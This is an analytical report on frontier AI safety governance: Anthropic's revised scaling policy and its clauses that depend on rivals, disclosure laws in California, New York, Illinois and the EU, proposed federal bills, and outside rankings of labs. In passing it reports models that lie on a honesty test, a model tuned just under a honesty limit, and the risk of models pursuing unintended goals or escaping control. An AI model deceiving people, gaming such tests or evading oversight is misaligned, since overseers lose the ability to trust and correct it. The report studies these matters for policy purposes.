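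Both promises to delay also depend on the term "highly capable". A model qualifies if it crosses the threshold for automated research. It does so if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed or will do so, plausibly in large part because of automation. For example, if models normally improve ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, at double the speed they would improve 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026, and admits it has been difficult to pin down.

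*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. The statements are compatible, but the policy applies the label "highly capable" to particular models, so it is unclear whether either promise to delay is now closer to taking effect. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

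The policy also sets conditions for using rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic judges that the industry's risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that others pose similar risks, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. These rules make the excuse more visible and slower to use, but they don't forbid it.

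### Other developers' clauses

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a safety framework in October 2025 referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Besides Anthropic, these were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's April 2025 version had the most detailed conditions. The company could lower its safeguards if it had rigorously confirmed that a rival had released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and share information showing that its safeguards were still stronger than the rival's.

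Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but kept the option of weaker security for a model if publicly available models with weaker protection were at least as capable. Microsoft's February 2025 framework compared a model's dangerous abilities with those of existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon's framework, from the same month, assessed how much help a model gave beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models.

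Meta's framework, also from February 2025, contained the most permissive test. A model reached the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. On a literal reading, if two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would be critical. The test has the same flaw as the strict definition of responsibility under which two polluting factories can both escape blame.

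Other industries seldom reason in this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require new systems to be at least as safe as the state of the art. Under some AI frameworks, by contrast, a competitor's failure can lower the standard.

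### What a company must know before it lowers a safeguard

Williams and colleagues divide the decision to lower a mitigation into three steps. The company must establish that a rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent mitigations, and that copying the rival would not meaningfully raise the total risk. The frameworks did not explain how companies would take any of these steps.

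A model's capabilities are hard to judge even for the company that built it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while still unsure whether the model needed them. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access to unpublished data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's research threshold. A company judging its rivals usually has only their public statements, which may omit results, use different tests or exaggerate. OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models, which helps but requires the rival's consent.

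Mitigations are even harder to assess. A company may keep its defences secret so that attackers can't study them, and a tester who sees only a model's answers may miss measures taken during training. Two companies can also get equivalent protection from different methods. Since developers seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring their own mitigations, they are unlikely to compare them accurately with a rival's.

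The effect on total risk depends on the danger. For example, copying a rival's weak filters might add little to the risk of misuse but a good deal to the risk of everyday accidents. The frameworks also didn't define how large an increase in risk counts as meaningful.

Even fairly good judgement at each step would not be enough. If a company has an 80% chance of being right about each of the three, and its errors are independent, it has only a 51% chance of being right about all of them. Its errors may also favour the same conclusion, since competitive pressure gives it reason to think well of its own safeguards and badly of a rival's. The company also faces a legal risk, because once it has guarded against a harm, it will find it difficult to claim later that the harm was unforeseeable.

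### How small concessions accumulate

Suppose that six firms start with the same level of risk. One decides that 10% more would be acceptable. The next compares itself with that firm and accepts 10% more again, and so on in turn. The sixth ends up at 1.1^6, or 1.77 times the original level. If the firms go round again, it ends up at 1.1^12, or 3.14 times. If each firm began with a separate 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would change as follows:

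| | Riskiest firm, compared with the start | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 | 5.9% |
| After one round | 1.77 | 8.2% |
| After two rounds | 3.14 | 14.1% |

At every step, the firm can truthfully report that it is only 10% riskier than an existing competitor, but that comparison doesn't show how much its own risk has increased. The firm that made the first concession, for example, raises its risk by 77% on its second turn, from 1.10 to 1.95 times the original level.

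A fixed baseline would prevent this. If each firm could go no more than 10% above the starting level, the total would never exceed 6.4%, no matter how many rounds there were. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline in one case. To decide whether a model could replace scarce weapons experts, it asks what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023, and a rival's reckless release doesn't change the answer.

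OpenAI's requirement to stay safer than the rival would also stop the erosion, but only if companies could measure one another's risk accurately. Suppose each firm overestimates the previous firm's risk by 20% and then sets its own risk 10% below that estimate. Its actual risk will be 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times the previous firm's. After six firms have done this, risk is 1.59 times its original level, and every firm believes it is safer than the one before.

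### For and against the new policy

The main defence of Anthropic's change is that it is honest. Williams and Freund, who contributed to the survey of frameworks, say in their commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and fall behind when it had to pause. It could keep the promise on paper and then use the exception, which would have tempted it to call its added risk small even if it wasn't. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise openly and explain why.

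The old policy may also have discouraged candour about danger. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold means an expensive pause, a company has a reason not to admit it. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and can acknowledge high risk without having to pause. But Williams and Freund point out that a pause would alarm people more than a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then defends releasing the model.

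Critics think the revision badly damaged trust in Anthropic. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Lost trust is especially damaging for conditional promises, because a firm that doubts its rival's word has less reason to be careful itself.

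Other companies may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that they will do this without adding anything like the new risk reports. The general upleveling promise, by contrast, encourages stronger safeguards. If six firms in turn each cut risk by 10% relative to the last, the sixth would be at 53% of the original level. But Anthropic has promised a serious effort to adopt a rival's mitigation only if it costs Anthropic no more than it costs the rival, and Anthropic need not delay a release to adopt it, so the expensive safeguards may not spread.

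Anthropic's chief executive believes that competition can spread good practice even without such promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits from the story. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that spreading good practice doesn't make up for this if even the best current practice is inadequate.

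The last dispute is about governments. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have credibly signaled serious danger and might have prompted action on the collective problem. Karnofsky expects that, without convincing evidence of danger, people would mostly have seen it as crying wolf. Williams and Freund also think that Anthropic, by its own reasoning, should have pushed harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and its sequel in November proposed principles for a law.

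Anthropic also began to slow down without waiting for its rivals. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, adds that it was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference shows roughly how much longer the company will wait if its rivals have to do the same.

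These steps count against the fear that Anthropic would never pause once it had dropped the promise. They also count against the strongest form of its collective-action argument, since Anthropic evidently thinks some delay is worthwhile even if no one else delays. But rivals can't rely on a voluntary pause to last, so it is less useful to them than a binding one. On balance, the new policy seems to describe more accurately what Anthropic would do under pressure, but to be less effective at changing what other companies do.

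### Why rivals' safety has to be observable

Whether a conditional promise applies depends on evidence about rivals, which may not match how safe they really are. Suppose Anthropic has five competitors with highly capable models, all of them careful, and each has an independent 90% chance of being able to prove it. The chance that all five can prove it is 59%. If each has only a 50% chance, the figure is 3%, and Anthropic's duty to match them would almost never apply even though all five were careful.

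Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start with strong future mitigations, which it could lower if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts with weaker ones and will add more if others do or if it has a clear lead. This change matters when nobody can tell how safe the competitors are, because Anthropic would previously have kept the strong mitigations by default and would now leave them out.

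If every developer copied the promise to match competitors' strong safety measures, none would have to act until the others had proved themselves safe, and an industry with poor safeguards could stay that way indefinitely without anyone breaking a promise. To avoid this, one developer has to act first, or all have to act together with an inspector they trust. Public goodwill is a poor substitute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but a favourable response doesn't commit them to anything and gives rivals nothing to check.

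Competition also makes the evidence harder to share. According to Zinner, Anthropic withheld some material from METR's published assessment because it could help other developers move faster. Competitors are therefore the readers least likely to see the evidence their own conditional promises would depend on. An outside reviewer who reads the full version and publishes a verdict can partly solve this. But Anthropic must arrange such a review only if its trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that the public can't judge its conclusions.

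## What the law makes every developer disclose

A developer that promises to match its rivals' safeguards needs to know what those safeguards are. The law can help by requiring every developer above a certain size to publish some of this information. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have taken this approach to frontier AI, and the United States has used it against chemical pollution since the 1980s.

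### Why one rule for everyone suits this problem

A regulator usually has to show that a company did something wrong before punishing it. That is difficult when many firms contribute to the danger and nobody knows which of them, if any, contributes most. A general duty to disclose applies to companies because of their size, regardless of fault, so the regulator can start collecting information before it suspects any particular firm. If the risks turn out to be very unequal, the disclosures may reveal a main offender.

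A general duty to disclose also protects honest firms. Suppose ten developers each find that their filters let through 5% of requests for help with a weapon. If only one publishes this, its customers may move to the other nine, whose filters are no better. If all ten must publish, customers have no reason to move.

In theory, firms might disclose their risks without a law. Suppose that ten firms have yearly risks of 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 1%, that each can prove its figure, and that the public assumes a silent firm has the average risk of all silent firms. If no firm discloses, that average is 0.55%, so the five safest firms gain by revealing their figures. The average among the other five is then 0.8%, so the firms at 0.6% and 0.7% disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the riskiest firm is silent and the public can infer its risk.

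Unravelling is unlikely in frontier AI, because developers can't prove how risky their models are. A developer that has run no tests has nothing to reveal, and outsiders can't distinguish it from one that is hiding bad results. Some developers may even prefer not to know how risky their models are. A disclosure law therefore works best if it requires companies to look for dangers as well as report them.

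Governments also have reason to want this information because it is hard to know when to regulate. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) warn that rules written too early may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave the public exposed. California responded by letting developers design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence and giving the state some power to check it. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025).

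### Four laws compared

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. It was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

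| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | More than 10^26 training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same | More than 10^25 operations, whatever the revenue |
| What the company must publish | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; under the code of practice, summaries of safety documents where necessary |
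| What goes only to the authority | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Same | Same | Technical documentation on request; incident reports; under the code, full safety documents |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |

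The three state laws share most of their wording. California's law lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). They include how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what mitigations it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must follow its framework and review it every year. If it makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

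Every frontier developer must report basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and restrictions, by the day of release. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

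New York goes a little further than California, which requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with it, name their main owners and pay a share of its costs. The office can write further rules and consider requiring more disclosure, so it could respond to vague reports without waiting for the legislature.

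The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires registration and adds yearly independent audits. It requires companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier for outsiders to compare many developers.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one accepted way to comply. Companies that sign the code send their full safety framework and model reports to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, but publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. The EU's regulator may therefore learn more than California's, while the public learns less. Confidential filings also give rivals little help in deciding whether to match a company's safeguards.

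The largest difference is in the fines. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.002% of that revenue, while the EU's would be $1.5 billion. If publishing an embarrassing test result would lose the company $20 million in business, a $1 million fine gives it little reason to publish, even if the state is certain to find out. Its main reason would have to be fear of the scandal if it were caught hiding the result.

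### Which dangers count

All three state laws are about catastrophic risk. They define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

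A thousand separate deaths from bad medical advice would fall outside this definition because no single incident would be large enough. Mass unemployment would also fall outside it. The laws therefore do little about everyday accidents or harms that build up gradually across the industry.

The definition handles two common excuses well. A model only has to contribute materially to the harm, so a developer can't excuse itself by pointing out that the attacker had other help. The laws also exclude information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it is available "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't defend its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives out the same information. This rules out the most dangerous form of the marginal-risk argument, in which each company justifies its model by pointing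 to the one released before it.

Under New York's law, a large developer may still argue that another person, company or factor was responsible for a catastrophe.

### Who falls outside

Smaller frontier developers are exempt from most of the state requirements. They must publish the basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, but they don't need a safety framework. The main fines also apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that ignores its duties doesn't face them.

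Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars and trained a model with 10^27 operations would count as small if it had not yet sold anything. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales rose sharply in January could avoid the full duties for almost twelve months.

The computing-power threshold leaves out another group. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's main duties but not the American ones. California's legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier may become catastrophically dangerous and said further legislation might then be needed.

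*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) warns that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses dangerous ones. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify this. These aims may conflict with accuracy, since counting the operations used to train a model is simpler than judging what it can do.

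Foreign developers are not exempt. California's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention where the company is based, and New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated in the state. Alibaba's retail business alone would take it past the revenue threshold. But outsiders may not know how much computing power a Chinese company used, and a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

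Open-weight models make enforcement harder still, because fining the developer doesn't remove the copies that other people have downloaded. The EU has more leverage over companies that want to sell other products in Europe, but downloaded copies would remain there too. The laws therefore have the least effect on the developers whose safeguards probably matter most for preventing misuse.

The last gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. Under SB 53, a developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it makes the model available to a third party for something other than developing or evaluating it. Until then, the public may not know that the model exists. The company's framework must explain how it manages risks from internal use. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule,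 which in California the company can choose.

The danger of automated AI research is likely to appear first in internal models. If a company pauses releases for safety reasons, as Anthropic did in November 2026, the law may also require less disclosure about its strongest models.

### What happened when factories had to report

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so the best evidence on mandatory disclosure comes from chemical regulation. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories that have at least ten full-time employees and handle more than a set quantity of a listed chemical must report how many pounds of it they release each year. The government publishes each factory's figures, but the law set no new limits on pollution.

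Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied what happened when the first figures came out in June 1989. Companies with higher emissions were more likely to appear in newspaper stories about pollution. On the day of publication, reporting companies' share prices fell relative to what the overall market's movement would predict, with an average loss of $4.1 million per company. Investors had evidently learned something from the figures, but a one-day fall can't show whether any company later polluted less.

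Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries. This is fairly good evidence that embarrassment, or the financial losses that came with it, changed behaviour.

Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by nearly half. Disclosure can't explain the whole decline, because Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990 and the government also ran a voluntary programme to reduce toxic emissions. Companies may also have moved their pollution elsewhere. Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova (1998), in *Toxics Release Information*, found that chemical companies that lost share value released less on their own sites but sent more waste to other sites, and the total amount of waste hardly changed.

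Some of the reported improvement may not have been real. A factory that processes 26,000 pounds of a chemical one year and 24,000 the next drops below the 25,000-pound reporting threshold, so its reported releases fall to zero even if its actual releases barely change. Bennear (2008) estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* that this effect could explain up to 40% of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts.

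*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared companies' figures with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match reductions in the air. It also tested the figures against Benford's law, which holds that in many collections of naturally varying numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Companies' figures for lead and nitric acid did not follow this pattern, which suggests that some were inaccurate. The companies may not have lied, since the law allows factories to estimate their releases instead of measuring them.

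Frontier AI developers have similar ways to look better without becoming safer. A developer could stay just below 10^26 operations, or move its riskiest work from public products to internal models, as chemical companies moved waste off site. The inventory probably did reduce pollution, but by less than the companies reported.

### What frontier AI lacks

The inventory's most useful feature was its common unit, pounds released, which let anyone rank factories quickly. AI developers, by contrast, publish summaries of tests they chose themselves, with their own definitions of success.

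Even if two developers ran identical tests, each could argue that the other's model is more dangerous. Suppose one model raises beginners' success rate at a laboratory task from 10% to 20%, while another, tested on a different group, raises it from 30% to 45%. The first developer can point out that the second model adds more percentage points (15 rather than 10), and the second developer can point out that the first model multiplies the success rate by more (2 rather than 1.5).

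Pounds were also an imperfect unit, because a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. The figures were still useful because a factory could compare its own with its neighbours' and with those from its past. AI regulators may get some of the same benefit without a true measure of catastrophic risk. For example, they could require every developer to report how often the same outside team defeated the developer's filters in 100 hours of trying. The public could follow that number over time, although developers might then concentrate on the test and neglect other dangers.

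Outsiders could also check the chemical figures against measurements of the air. They have no comparable check for AI, because the most important evidence is on the developer's own computers. An outsider can test a public model's answers but can't tell from them whether the company ignored a warning during training.

Disclosure also puts weaker pressure on companies through their share prices. This pressure affects only companies with traded shares, and one bad test result may hardly move the price of a company as large and varied as Google. Customers and employees may matter more, but they are unlikely to read a long safety report, so their influence depends largely on whether somebody turns the reports into a comparison they can use.

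### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Businesses worry about having to follow several sets of rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a patchwork of state laws would be costly and confusing, and calls for a single federal law that overrides them. A fixed cost also takes a larger share of revenue from smaller firms. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million but 0.01% for one with sales of $50 billion.

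So far the state laws are quite uniform. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws substantially harmonized and says they have created a national standard in practice. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* goes further and describes them as an apparently coordinated set that brings American regulation closer to the EU's. A company can also meet its duty to report on a new model with the technical document it would normally publish at release. The cost argument will be stronger if other states write their own definitions.

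Secrecy is a harder problem. Attackers may learn from a detailed report where a filter is weak, or rivals may learn how to build a better model. The results of tests for dangerous capabilities also reveal how advanced a model is, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, such information can make the leaders less careful.

The state laws let developers remove whatever they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This is a reasonable compromise, but the developer makes the first decision about what to hide. The chemical law is stricter. A factory can withhold a chemical's name as a trade secret, but it must still give a general description and the quantity released. A similar rule for AI might let a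 company conceal how a safeguard works but require it to disclose how often the safeguard failed.

The most serious objection is that companies can comply fully without being safe. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own commitments or found a way around them in the past two years. The criticism applies more to the American laws than to the EU's, which requires developers of the largest models to reduce serious risks.

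State laws may encourage vagueness because they punish companies for breaking their own frameworks. A company that promises 1,000 hours of testing breaks the law if it does 900, but one that promises only "appropriate testing" could probably do 100 legally. Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk, which is unfortunate because they are the ones rivals and inspectors can check.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues similarly see SB 53 as a first step that will inform later policy. This is a good defence of a law's first few years, but it becomes weaker if the disclosures show that safeguards are inadequate and nobody has the power to act.

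### What Congress might add

Three proposals in Congress would supply some of that power. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it would add | Stage on December 4, 2026 |
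|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Review by independent organisations, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan; not passed |
| MONITOR Act | A licence before a company can release an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the checks | New bill from Senator Adam Schiff; not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards and liability for harm that models unintentionally cause to third parties | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |

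The FRONTIER Act has changed a good deal since Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that their version would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. It divided developers by size. As Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* explains, every frontier developer would report on its new models, and large ones would also need an outsider to certify that they followed their own frameworks. For very large developers, a licensed organisation would judge whether the safety practices were good enough, which answers the box-ticking objection. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

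The MONITOR Act would put existing practice into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most powerful models and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own. A licensing law would give companies clearer rules and make it harder for officials to treat one developer more leniently than another.

Only the SAFE AI Act would deal directly with the speed of development, including inside companies. It would let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or how much it puts into building frontier models, and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that the centre could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. Emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months.

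The prospects for all three are uncertain. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Disagreements over scope could also hold up a federal law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that seemingly small differences over definitions have often blocked legislation. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

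## Public rankings of companies by outside groups

Few people will read long safety reports, so several non-profit and academic groups turn what developers disclose into grades, scores or lists of broken promises. These groups have no legal powers and depend on publicity for influence, but they can cover every major developer in any country.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The best-known ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out about twice a year. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, its fourth, the staff collected evidence about nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

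| Domain | Indicators | Example of what an indicator covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether outside experts test a model before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on public safety tests |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether danger thresholds are concrete and measurable |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for employees who report problems |
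| Information sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models |

The evidence came from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports up to June 3, 2026, and from a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI (now SpaceXAI) did not.

Seven outside reviewers, most of them professors of machine learning or experts on AI governance, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided which mattered most. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averaged them. If three reviewers gave a company a B, a C and a D in one domain, the company would score (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2, which is a C. The overall score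 is the average of the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 | Overall, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | D |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D |
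| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Not rated |

Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta got a better grade, and four got a worse one. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Some of these changes may be small, since OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The institute also added two indicators, on companies' responses to serious incidents and on military use of their models, which could lower a company's grade even if it had changed nothing.

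The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what rivals do. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The timing only partly supports this, because OpenAI added its clause about competitors before Anthropic dropped its implied pledge to pause.

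### What the grades say about a main offender

No company did better than a C+, and even the top three got a D or D+ for existential safety. So although Anthropic's score is eight times Mistral's, the danger may not come mainly from a few companies. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine had run a controlled trial of how much the flagship model under review would help people cause harm. This calls for a rule that covers every developer, because pressing only the lowest-scoring companies would not fix the problem at the others.

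A low grade also does not measure how dangerous a company is, because none of the 37 indicators measures how capable its models are or how many people use them. Suppose 1,000 people ask a well-known model for help with a weapon and its filters stop 95% of them, while 20 people ask an obscure model whose filters stop half. The first model helps 50 people and the second helps 10, so the company with much better filters accounts for five times as much misuse. This could change if attackers learned which model had weaker filters and switched to it.

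The mismatch may be greater for loss of control, where the most capable models probably pose the most risk. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the highest grades, as racing towards AI that improves itself. DeepSeek, which got an F, didn't have one of the ten most capable models when the institute chose which companies to grade.

A good grade doesn't rule out serious harm today either. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was facing questions about whether its technology had helped to target a girls' school in Iran, where a missile strike killed around 120 people. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system.

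A low grade may also hide good practice. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. This matters especially for Chinese companies, which may follow government rules without publishing voluntary policies of their own, so the institute gives its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. Mistral told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the method penalises open-weight models, because the businesses that use them can add their own safety controls. This is fair for responsible businesses, but a malicious user can also remove the existing controls.

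The grades are therefore more useful for deciding which companies to question than for assigning blame. If a company gets an F for risk assessment, an inspector has good reason to ask what tests it has run.

### Checking companies against their own promises

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, compares companies' actions with their promises. Its Watchtower dashboard records changes to safety policies and apparent violations of them. The group also has a tracker that rates companies on the promises they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

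Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several of the project's cases:

| Company | Promise | What the Midas Project found | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Not to deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | A week after publishing this limit, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% | The limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding |
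| OpenAI | To add safeguards against a model pursuing unintended goals once it reached "high" ability in cybersecurity | It released such a model in February 2026, and its own safety report acknowledged that the safeguards might appear to fall short | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule covered only models that could also work alone for long periods |
| Google | To repeat its safety evaluations after a material increase in performance | An updated model scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1%, but Google pointed to evaluations of the earlier model | The earlier evaluations applied, and further ones had confirmed that the new model was safe |

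This method doesn't require anyone to agree on how to measure danger. It works best when the promise is precise, as in xAI's case, where the only dispute is whether coding models were exempt. OpenAI's case depends much more on how one reads the policy.

Outside groups can also easily check whether a company meets its deadlines. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework that consisted largely of placeholders. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reports that the Midas Project then found xAI had missed its own May 10 deadline for the final version. xAI published that version in August.

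The main weakness of this method, which the state laws share, is that it favours companies that avoid precise promises. DeepSeek has no safety framework, so it could look better on a list of violations than a company that set itself ten demanding limits and broke one. A precise limit may also encourage companies to aim just below it. A later xAI model scored 49% on the test with the 50% limit, which could mean that xAI had made the model more honest or had only done enough to pass.

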